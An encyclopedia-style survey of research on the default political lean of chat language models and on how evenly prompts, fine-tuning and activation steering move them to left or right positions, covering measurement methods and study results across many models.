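# Default political lean in language models and how evenly they can be steered to opposing positions

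## What are a default lean and steerability, and how are they measured?

A large language model's default lean is the political direction of its answers when nobody has given it a side, a character to play or a description of the user. By default, the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually give answers closer to the political left than to the right on topics such as taxes, abortion and immigration.

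A model's default lean can shift when a company instructs it to write as a conservative columnist, a user mentions being a Democrat, or an engineer retrains it on new text. Steerability is how well such an intervention brings the model's answers to a chosen position. Researchers disagree about whether models can be steered as well to the right as to the left, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure steerability. Some studies measure how far the answers move, while others measure how close they end up to the chosen position. A model that starts off-centre can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

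### How a chat model is made

Developers begin with pre-training. They train a neural network on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The result is usually called a base model, the term used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts.

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how a base model and an assistant model respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, completes it with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, then John McCain, then a deadline in a gambling law, as a scraped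 web page might. Tülu 3, an assistant model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In the classic recipe that Lambert describes, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train the base model on well-made examples of questions with answers. Next they collect judgements about which of several answers is better and use these to train a reward model, a second network that gives any piece of text a single quality score. Then the assistant writes many answers to each prompt in a large set, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

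Developers now also reward models for results a computer can check, such as a correct sum or a program that runs. A question about the death penalty has no answer to check, so post-training affects a model's response to it most directly through the example answers and the preference judgements, which come from people or from another model.

### Ways of steering

The most common tool is the persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person with given views or traits. It often sits in the system prompt, which is text that a company places before the conversation and that the user may never see. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) wrote personas of 70 to 250 words in the second person ("You believe..."), at three strengths from moderate to hardline. Other researchers use much shorter prompts. In one of the methods tested in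 *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) just told the model to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat.

An asker cue tells the model who the user is without assigning the model a role. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, precede each question with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." If the model's answers then move right, the likely explanation is accommodation, a form of sycophancy in which the model shifts toward what the user seems to want to hear. The related-work review in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) credits Neplenbroek and colleagues with distinguishing "I am" prompts, which describe the user, from "You are" prompts, which assign the model a role.

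The contrast is less clear in practice, because a model could treat "as a conservative Republican" as a soft instruction about what to write. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some instruction-following almost certainly contributes to their results. Terminology adds to the confusion, as the literature review in *Framing the Narrative* (2026) shows that some researchers discuss adaptation to political context as sycophancy and others as steerability. These terms imply a judgment, since steerability sounds like a feature and sycophancy like a fault, so it is safer to look at what the prompt contained.

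Prompts leave the model unchanged. Further training, or fine-tuning, alters its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in the network, and so shifts its answers for every later user. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the network's internal activity while it produces an answer. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) fed left-leaning and right-leaning prompts to a model, recorded the activity at chosen layers, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights, scaled to length one, give a direction v in the space of possible activity. Steering replaces the activity h at that layer with h + αv, where the size of α sets the strength and its sign sets the side. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) gives the general form of this formula. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used a related method on 256 components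 of a small Llama model and moved its quiz position toward whichever side the researchers had chosen.

In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) consider retraining and activation steering generally more effective than prompting. But both require access to the model's internals, and most users can only write prompts.

### Left of whom?

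Political scientists usually separate an economic axis from a social one. *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2020), the codebook of a large survey of experts on political parties, defines the economic left as wanting government to play an active role in the economy and the economic right as wanting a reduced one. The typical issues are taxes, regulation, privatisation and the welfare state. The social axis goes by several names. In the *Chapel Hill Expert Survey Trend File, 1999-2019* (2022), it runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. The *Questionnaire Expert Survey* has a plainer version, in which experts say whether a party favours or opposes liberal policies on abortion, homosexuality, divorce and euthanasia. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, labels the ends of its social axis libertarian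 and authoritarian, so "left-libertarian", a common verdict on chat models, means economically left and socially permissive.

None of this establishes where the political centre is, and the centre differs between countries. Bakker and colleagues relied on 421 experts, each a specialist in one of 32 countries, to place 277 parties. The questions may also have to differ between countries. The *Questionnaire Expert Survey* has an item on state ownership of industry for Bolivia, Brazil and four other Latin American countries, and an item on deregulation for the rest. Support for universal tax-funded health care marks a speaker as left of centre in the United States, but it indicates very little about a speaker's position in Britain, where the Conservative Party also backs a tax-funded health service.

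"Left-leaning" therefore means "left of some group", such as a national public, a party's voters, or a set of legislators. The choice of group can change the result, since a model might be left of the average American adult but right of the average Democratic voter. If a study names no group, it compares the model with the midpoint of a scale, and the scale's author decides where that midpoint falls.

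### The instruments

Orientation quizzes are the quickest way to score a model's political lean. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and places the respondent at a point on two axes. Bućan and colleagues used a similar 70-item questionnaire, with five answers per item and axes that run from 0 to 100. A quiz needs no human respondents, so it is easy to repeat across models and prompts, but the result is not based on a comparison with any group of people. The wording and format of the items can also shift a score considerably.

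Opinion surveys let researchers compare a model's answers with people's. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, along with the answers of thousands of respondents to each poll. They could then compare a model's answers with those of the US public as a whole or of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. The resulting dataset, OpinionQA, is in English and covers only the US. Later researchers have reused both its questions and the method.

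Voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, compare a user's answers to policy statements with the positions of parties in a real election. Those parties serve as the reference group. Bućan and colleagues describe a study in which Batzner and colleagues had six commercial models play the leaders of German parliamentary groups and respond to 418 such statements. Batzner and colleagues reported a weakness in this design, which is that a model can miss a party's position either because its answers do not shift toward that party or because it does not know the party's platform.

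People rarely ask an assistant to answer multiple-choice questions, so other researchers collect free text and have people or models judge it. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), the model plays a character in a story that unfolds over several turns, and at each turn it has to say what matters more. In one story, the police install AI cameras to stop muggings, a privacy group asks the character to sue, crime falls, and the character receives a warning for a minor infraction. OpenAI and Anthropic also evaluate written answers, checking, for example, whether the model refuses or handles left-wing and right-wing versions of the same request differently. Miehling and colleagues note that a forced yes or no may poorly approximate how a model behaves in use, while a judge of free text, especially another model, introduces biases that are hard to separate from what is being studied.

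### Comparing a model with survey respondents

For survey questions the standard measure comes from Santurkar and colleagues. They read off the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter, leave out refusals, and rescale the rest to sum to one. That gives a distribution over the options, just as the human respondents do. Alignment between the two is

A = (1/|Q|) × Σ [1 − W(q) / (N − 1)]

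where Q is the set of questions, |Q| is their number, the sum runs over every question q, N is the number of answer options to that question, and W(q) is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each share of probability times the number of steps it has to move. The most that W can be is N − 1, when everyone is at one end and the model at the other. Dividing by it keeps the score between 0 and 1, with 1 a perfect match.

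Counting steps matters because survey answers are ordered. Suppose every respondent says "a great deal". A model that always gives "a fair amount" is nearly right, while one that always gives "not at all" is as wrong as it can be. A measure that ignored the order would give both models the same score.

In an invented example, a question has three options, ordered from most left-wing to most right-wing. The model's probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, while Democrats split 50/30/20 and Republicans 15/25/60. Matching the Democrats requires moving 10 points of probability two steps, from the first option to the last, which is a distance of 0.10 × 2 = 0.20. Dividing by N − 1 = 2 gives a normalised distance of 0.10. Matching the Republicans requires moving 45 points two steps and 5 points one step, which is a distance of 0.95, or 0.475 when normalised. The model's alignment on this question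 is therefore 0.90 with Democrats and 0.525 with Republicans.

The score reflects spread as well as direction. If the model gave the first option every time, its distance from the Democrats would rise from 0.10 to 0.35, even though that option is the Democrats' favourite. A low score can therefore mean either that a model leans away from the group or that it gives the group's most common answer too often. Törnberg and Schimmel also report the share of questions on which the model is closer to Democrats than to Republicans. This is easier to understand, but it counts a question the same whether the model is slightly closer or much closer.

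### Displacement, attainment and stability

Two distances measure how a model responds to steering. Displacement is how far its answers move from the default, and attainment is how close they come to the target. Bućan and colleagues call attainment "proximity" and describe the two measures as effort and attainment.

On an invented scale from 0 (far right) to 100 (far left), a model might score 70 by default. It receives one instruction to take a far-right position and another to take a far-left position.

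| | Steered right | Steered left |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 70 | 70 |
| Target | 0 | 100 |
| Steered answer | 15 | 92 |
| Displacement | 55 | 22 |
| Distance left to the target | 15 | 8 |
| Share of the available room covered | 79% | 73% |

Bućan and colleagues found that, on their economic axis, the model moved much further right than left but ended farther from the right-hand target than from the left-hand one. The same answers therefore show that it steers more easily to the right if researchers measure displacement (how far it moved), but more easily to the left if they measure attainment (how close it got to the target). Bućan and colleagues argue that claims of greater steerability toward the right may only reflect where models start.

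Part of the gap in displacement is a ceiling effect, meaning that answers move little toward a position because they are already near that end of the scale. The invented model starts at 70, so it can move at most 30 points left. Miehling and colleagues distinguish this from real resistance, where a model has room to move but doesn't. Their steerability index is the distance from the default to the extreme minus the distance that remains after steering, all divided by the full width of the scale. The invented model scores 0.55 to the right and 0.22 to the left. Because the divisor is the whole scale rather than the room on that side, the index in effect measures displacement, and the side with more room can still score higher. Dividing by the available room instead, as in the last row of the table, nearly closes the gap.

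A weakness of attainment is that it depends on the choice of target. Few actual conservatives sit at the far end of every question. If the target were a typical right-wing voter at 30, the answer of 15 would overshoot by 15 points, and a stronger instruction would increase the overshoot. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measures the distance between the requested and achieved positions and divides it into miscalibration, meaning too much or too little of the requested change, and side effects, meaning changes that nobody requested. If a model told to favour lower taxes also turns against abortion, the shift on abortion is a side effect.

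Both distances are usually averages, which can hide how much the answers vary. Stability is how little steered answers vary across repeated runs, rewordings, related questions or turns of a conversation. Suppose the invented model lands at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 when steered right five times, and at 91, 92, 92, 92 and 93 when steered left. The means are still 15 and 92, but a user who asks once for the right-wing view could get anything from a hardline answer to a moderate one. Some of this variation arises because models choose words partly at random, which is why Bućan and colleagues ran every condition ten times. Repeated runs of identical prompts cannot show whether a position holds after a rewording or a sceptical follow-up question, so a study has to test for those separately.

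## Which way do models answer when no side is assigned?

In most tests, chat models' unsteered answers fall to the left of the people or parties the researchers chose for comparison. How far left depends on the comparison group and on whether the model must pick an option or can write a paragraph. A few models, most notably Grok, do not fit this pattern. Nearly all of these studies record only a model's unsteered position, so they do not measure displacement or attainment.

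### Beside voters, legislators and judges

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison between models and people, and an updated version covers models from 2026. The researchers gave 43 models questions that three groups of Americans had already answered. Voters had answered 46 policy questions in the Cooperative Election Study, a national survey of about 60,000 people. Members of Congress had voted on 1,221 bills and resolutions since 2007, and Supreme Court justices had decided 1,749 cases since 2006. The prompts gave the models a role but no political side, for example "Pretend you are a U.S. voter being surveyed about your political preferences."

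Aldahoul and colleagues placed voters and models on one line using principal components analysis, which finds the single dimension along which people's answers vary together the most. On the 2022 survey, the average strong Republican scores about +4.2 and the average strong Democrat about −3. Every model they scored fell on the Democratic side. The most liberal models, including GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM 5 Turbo, were considerably to the left of the average strong Democrat. The most conservative, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

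The same models look more moderate when compared with politicians and judges. On the main axis of congressional voting, they spread across the gap between the two parties. On Supreme Court cases, every model is to the left of moderate conservatives such as John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, yet most agree with Democratic and Republican appointees at about the same rate. The rates are similar partly because the Court decides many cases unanimously or nearly so, and in those cases a model cannot agree with only one side. Aldahoul and colleagues also place the models to the left of most Democratic legislators on a second axis, usually read as civil rights and social justice, but they are inconsistent about which end of that axis is conservative, so I would not rely on that result.

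Both results can hold because members of Congress are far more partisan than voters, so someone who takes one side four times in five resembles a committed partisan in a survey but a moderate in the House. Aldahoul and colleagues measure how much each person or model mixes the two sides by coding one side's answers as +1 and the other's as −1 and taking the variance. This equals 1 − m², where m is the average of the codes, so it is 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for an even split. On the survey questions, models average 0.60, or about 82 per cent of answers on one side, and strong partisans among the voters average 0.61. On bills, the typical model's variance is 0.66, or about 79 per cent with one party, so models are hardly less one-sided there. The typical member of Congress has a variance of 0.19, which means voting with the party about 95 per cent of the time.

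Court cases need a different explanation, because the typical model's variance on them is 0.99, close to that of a coin toss. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the text of a case or a bill rarely makes clear which answer is the conservative one. A model with a lean may therefore be unable to apply it, so its votes average out near the middle. The rankings of individual models fit this reading. GLM 5 Turbo is among the most liberal models on the survey but among the most conservative on both bills and cases. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE is among the most liberal on bills but among the most conservative on the survey. If all three tests measured the same disposition well, the rankings would not change so much. The survey is probably the better guide to what users see, since people are more likely to ask a chatbot about abortion or taxes than about how to vote on a particular bill.

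A model's average can also hide strong positions that offset one another. Aldahoul and colleagues rescaled the scores so that strong Democrats average 0 and strong Republicans average 1, which puts the median voter at about 0.30. Across all model-topic pairs, about half of the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat and only about 3 per cent were to the right of the average strong Republican. Much of the divergence beyond these averages was on health care, government spending, climate and welfare. Most models fell between the two averages on gun control, immigration and taxes. Mistral Large took liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion, but a strongly conservative one on policing.

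Models answer somewhat differently when told to pretend to be a voter than when given no role. When Aldahoul and colleagues removed the instruction to pretend, the answers of 33 models still agreed with the originals at a kappa of about 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When asked to answer "as an LLM", several models refused to take positions. The survey result therefore describes the positions models choose when they are willing to take one.

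Results from 2023 were more mixed. Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models with respondents to the Pew polls, and only two, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were closest to liberals. Most of the others were closest to moderates. On the alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match, text-davinci-003 reached 0.721 with liberals, 0.683 with conservatives and 0.661 with the very conservative. Those gaps are small, but the model's answers also varied far less than any group's, with more than 99 per cent approval of Joe Biden, and this lowers its score with every group. Both text-davinci models still gave conservative answers on some topics, such as religion.

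### Orientation quizzes

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. On the Political Compass Test, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. Both axes run from −10 to 10, and negative scores mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social one. On a quiz that matches people to parties, the models were closer to the Democrats and Greens than to the Republicans and Libertarians. On its British edition, they were closer to Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than to the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists.

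Unlike the other tests, the Nolan Test classified most of the models as centrist. The World's Smallest Political Quiz also has an economic and a personal axis, but it classified most of them as progressive. On average, 11 per cent of responses were unusable. The figure for GPT-4 was 33 per cent, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. Rozado repeated questions that got unusable responses up to ten times, so the scores partly reflect answers that models gave after first declining.

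Quiz results for current models come mainly from hobbyists. A systems engineer who goes by Zapador ran the Political Compass Test at least five times on each of many models, according to The Blaze's *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing* (2026). Most models scored in the left-libertarian quadrant, but three recent versions of Grok scored on or to the right of the economic centre line. This evidence is weak because it comes from an amateur's project reported by a partisan conservative outlet, but the results for models other than Grok agree with what Rozado found more than two years earlier.

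### Parties in Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Japan

American studies can compare models with only two major parties. In Germany, *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available models, including several versions of Llama, a Mistral model and DeepSeek R1, on the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2025 federal election. Each model was asked to give its opinion as "Yes", "Neutral" or "No". It earned full credit with a party for the same answer, half credit for an answer one step away and none for the opposite answer.

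Exler and colleagues calculated a single left-right score for each model by dividing the seats of an imaginary parliament among the five main parties according to how well the model agreed with each. They numbered the parties by where they sit in the chamber, from −1 for Die Linke on the far left to +1 for the AfD on the far right, and averaged these numbers over the seats. The models scored 13.5 per cent to the left of centre with the German statements and 15.0 per cent with an English translation, and larger models were further left.

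The scoring keeps those percentages small, because any set of answers agrees partly with every party. Suppose a model agrees 65 per cent of the time with each of the three parties on the left, 50 per cent with the centre-right CDU/CSU and 40 per cent with the AfD. If imaginary seats are allocated in proportion to agreement, the model scores only 11 per cent to the left. Exler and colleagues contrast the models with the real parliament, which falls to the right of centre on the same measure. The comparison is loose, because a voter gives the whole vote to one party, and may do so for tactical reasons, while the scoring divides a model's seats among all five.

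Danish researchers reached a similar result with newer models. They asked models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, quizzes that match voters with candidates. The data are from February and March 2026. All of the models fell at the centre or left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, 2026).

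The same team then asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters built from real candidates' answers. The chatbots favoured the far-left Red–Green Alliance, but also the centrist Moderates and the economically right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. A left-right average would not show whether a model neglects particular parties in this way.

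Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 Lower House election. All five similarly converged on the Communist Party when a profile held left-leaning positions. The profiles supplied the political views, so the study tested advice rather than default lean, but it suggests that models favour a single party among several on the same side.

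The main counter-evidence comes from a Swedish study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026), which reports no clear preference for any party. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers led by Chalmers had Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, GPT and Grok carry out 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues. They classified just over 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral, and compared them with the parties' positions. The models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral.

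Sweden and Denmark have similar party systems, so national politics alone is unlikely to explain why their results differ. The Danish team asked models for positions, while the Swedish team asked for analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, in which a model can avoid taking a side. In some tasks, the Swedish team also told the models which side to argue, and the models largely complied. Texts written for an assigned side reveal little about a model's default lean, and they will pull the average toward the middle if both sides are assigned equally often.

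### What American readers see

Quizzes and party positions don't show whether ordinary people would notice a slant. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions. Americans then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which model had written each one. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) lists 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people.

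In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), readers judged nearly all of the models' answers to be left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in seven of the eight. If only Republicans had seen a slant, the most likely explanation would have been the distance between their own views and the answers. Readers rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, with a slant about four times that of Google's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so some of the slants that Democrats saw must have been slight.

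For example, on the death penalty, a model from Alibaba recommended abolition, arguing that execution leaves no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers rated that answer as left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

In a second experiment, the researchers used a simple form of steering: they told models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers. This measures displacement, here from a left-leaning default toward what readers see as the centre. The perceived slant shrank, particularly among Republicans, and readers thought the answers were better. The neutral answers used more words such as "balance" and "complex". A short instruction can evidently remove much of the slant in a written answer, but the result does not show whether the same model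 would choose differently if it had to pick a side.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round covering the major models available in late summer 2025. Readers again rated every model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, and even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five. People of all parties rated answers higher in quality when they considered them unslanted.

These ratings measure perceived bias, and Hall accepts that people may see a factually correct answer as biased. The researchers chose questions that depend more on values than on facts, which reduces the problem. They also found that models often disagree with human readers when grading political slant, which is a reason for caution about the many studies that use models as graders.

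### Short answers and full ones

In June 2026 the Washington Post put questions from the Stanford and Dartmouth study to newer models. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, sorted the answers by hand according to whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Its answers favoured abolishing the electoral college, higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care.

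The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the left-only shares for the other models: 70 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Gab's Arya, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the remaining 93 per cent. With about 30 questions per model, the gap between Claude and Grok is a single question. Schaul asked every question five times as a check and found the shares fairly stable.

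The prompt limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. Two opposing arguments are hard to fit into that space, so a model that would normally present both may keep only the one it ranks first. Gemini did fit both in, but the limit still makes one-sided answers more likely, so the 80 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT users normally get only one side. OpenAI and Google both told the Post that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect normal use. In Anthropic's own evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about as even-handed as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

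A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, removed the Post's constraints one after another. Its last step also kept only questions where at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excluded questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.

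| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Some lean remained after the answers became less one-sided. In the last condition, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side, though most discussed both sides. Two-thirds of its answers were at least somewhat left of centre overall, but only 10.5 per cent were solidly left. Of Claude's answers, 29.5 per cent showed some leftward preference, and 81.1 per cent were even-handed overall. Other AI models scored the answers and the author spot-checked the scores, so the exact figures are less reliable than the drop from one condition to the next.

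Aldahoul and colleagues came closer to everyday use by testing models on questions from real conversations. They took the users' questions from 1,019 political conversations with ChatGPT, dating from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era, and gave them to five newer models. Three other models labeled each answer conservative, neutral or liberal, and the majority label counted. The net lean below is the liberal share minus the conservative share across the 883 conversations that all three judges scored.

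| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 12.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 |
| Original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 |

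Most answers are neutral, and among the rest, liberal answers outnumber conservative ones for every model. This lean is much milder than survey questions suggest for the same kind of model, as one would expect if real questions leave more room to explain and less need to choose. The judges agreed only modestly, with an average kappa of 0.38, so the order of the models is uncertain. The liberal direction of the lean is more certain because it is the same in all six rows.

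### Grok, Gemini and chatbots sold as conservative

The evidence conflicts on Grok, which Elon Musk's company promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI. In the first round of the Stanford and Dartmouth study, readers rated the company's models the second most left-slanted, and in the late summer 2025 round they rated Grok the most left-slanted. But Aldahoul and colleagues found Grok models the most conservative on average in their survey comparison, though still on the Democratic side. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had clearly changed in response to the new politics in Washington.

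These results conflict partly because Grok's lean varies by topic. In the replayed conversations, Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest share of conservative answers and the second-largest share of non-neutral ones. It leaned conservative on war and the military and on surveillance, and liberal on criminal justice and the economy. About a third of its conservative answers seem to have come from one group of prompts that asked for alternative histories involving the Nazis, and it is doubtful that "conservative" is a useful label for those. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-only answers than right-only ones. Its answer on transgender rights presented only the right-leaning side, which, as The Decoder observes, matches Musk's public position. The Swedish researchers also found that Grok differed from the other models on migration,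 crime and gender. Grok's average can therefore look moderate even when it takes strong positions on both sides.

Gemini usually presents both sides, and it was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for conquering territory. Balanced written answers do not imply a centrist choice when the format requires one. Aldahoul and colleagues placed every model they scored on the Democratic side of the voter scale, and they chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of the liberal-leaning models on gun control. In Zapador's quiz runs, a small version, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was the furthest left of the mainstream models when it answered without a reasoning step. These results come from different versions of Gemini, so they are only loosely comparable.

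A chatbot's branding is a poor guide to its default political lean. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises Arya as a chatbot with Christian values and conservative principles, but Schaul found that it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The Post accessed the models through a developer interface and supplied its own instructions. If Gab relies on instructions in its app to make Arya conservative, the test may have missed some of their effect.

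The newest models differ most sharply when made to choose a candidate. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one person without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok recommended Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97 per cent. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same direct question, so few users would have seen this behaviour unless they pressed for it.

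When both models could search the web, Grok looked more often for positions on immigration, taxes and crime, and cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of its answers. ChatGPT looked more often for positions on health care and abortion, and sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican. When Convovo switched off search for a sample of 30 races and supplied the candidates' names, GPT-6.1 Sol still picked a Democrat in 24 races, picked a Republican in one and declined in five. Grok declined in 27 and picked a Democrat in three. The sample is small, but it suggests that Grok's preference for Republicans came mostly from what it searched for and read, while GPT-6.1 Sol leaned toward Democrats even without search.

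## How much of the measured lean depends on the test?

Researchers designed most political tests for people, but features that matter less to people, such as the order of the answer options, strongly affect language models' answers. Small changes in wording, language or format can move a model's score by several points. They rarely move it out of the left-leaning half of the scale, but one Swiss study found that the same models looked left-wing on a questionnaire and centrist on real referendum bills. This evidence concerns default lean, not displacement or attainment, but it also matters for steering, because a small displacement is weak evidence of steering if a rewording could have caused it.

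### Forced choices and free answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues made the best-known criticism of this kind of testing in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They found 12 earlier papers that used the Political Compass Test on language models. Ten of these used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four answer options, none of which is neutral.

Röttger and colleagues gave the 62 statements to ten models without forcing them to choose an answer. Three GPT models never picked one, and even the model that answered most often, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 63 per cent argued both sides and only 6 per cent were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore often makes a model pick a side when it would otherwise have argued both.

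The researchers then took the two models that complied best under pressure, GPT-3.5 and the same Mistral model, and tried ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your view" in place of "What is your opinion". Each model's two most distant results were farther apart than the quiz's website placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing depending on the wording. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

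The answers changed again when Röttger and colleagues asked the two models to respond in free text, for example by writing a blog post that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. No statement flipped from disagreement to agreement. About two-thirds of the changes on the economic axis were toward the right, and most of those on the social axis were toward the libertarian end.

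Every flip was toward disagreement, so the models may just have been more inclined to disagree in free text, with no change in their politics. A left-leaning model agrees mainly with left-wing economic statements, so switching to disagreement moves its economic score right. Most of the social statements express traditional or authoritarian views, so disagreeing with more of them moves the social score toward libertarian.

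Later researchers changed the tests in several ways. *Framing the Narrative* pairs a five-point agreement scale with open-text answers, because a tendency to agree can distort results on the scale. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) replaces survey items with open-ended requests that imitate real chat logs, partly because a model may recognise a closed question as a test and answer it differently. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) adds examples from human survey data to the prompt. This makes the answers less variable, but according to the paper, the measured bias still depends on how the prompt is built.

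### An unbalanced quiz

The Political Compass Test's statements are also unbalanced. Törnberg and Schimmel classified them by hand and found 36 where agreement counts as right-wing, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", and only 20 where it counts as left-wing. The other six, including one on astrology, had no clear political direction. Nearly all of the imbalance is on the social axis, where they counted 25 right-wing statements and 10 left-wing ones.

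A respondent who tends to agree with whatever it reads will therefore score further right. Törnberg and Schimmel put the shift at about +0.26 on a scale from −2 to +2. That figure, (36 − 20) / 62, is the score of someone who answers "agree" to every statement, so a weaker tendency to agree would produce a smaller shift.

For a model with this habit, a left-wing score is stronger evidence of a left lean than it first appears, because the habit pushes its score to the right. The six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested had average scores between −1.23 and −0.42.

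The argument fails for a model that tends to disagree, since the same imbalance would then push its score left. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, all seven models chose "disagree" options slightly more often than "agree" options. This could reflect either a habit of disagreeing or left-wing views, because a consistent left-winger would also reject 36 statements and accept 20. Telling the two apart requires a version of each statement with the opposite political meaning.

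A model's tendency to pick answers by their position in the list can matter even more. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Navigating the digital spectrum*, 2026) reconstructed the quiz's hidden scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the quiz's website. They found that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0.0 on the economic axis and about +4.36 on the social one, on scales from −10 to +10.

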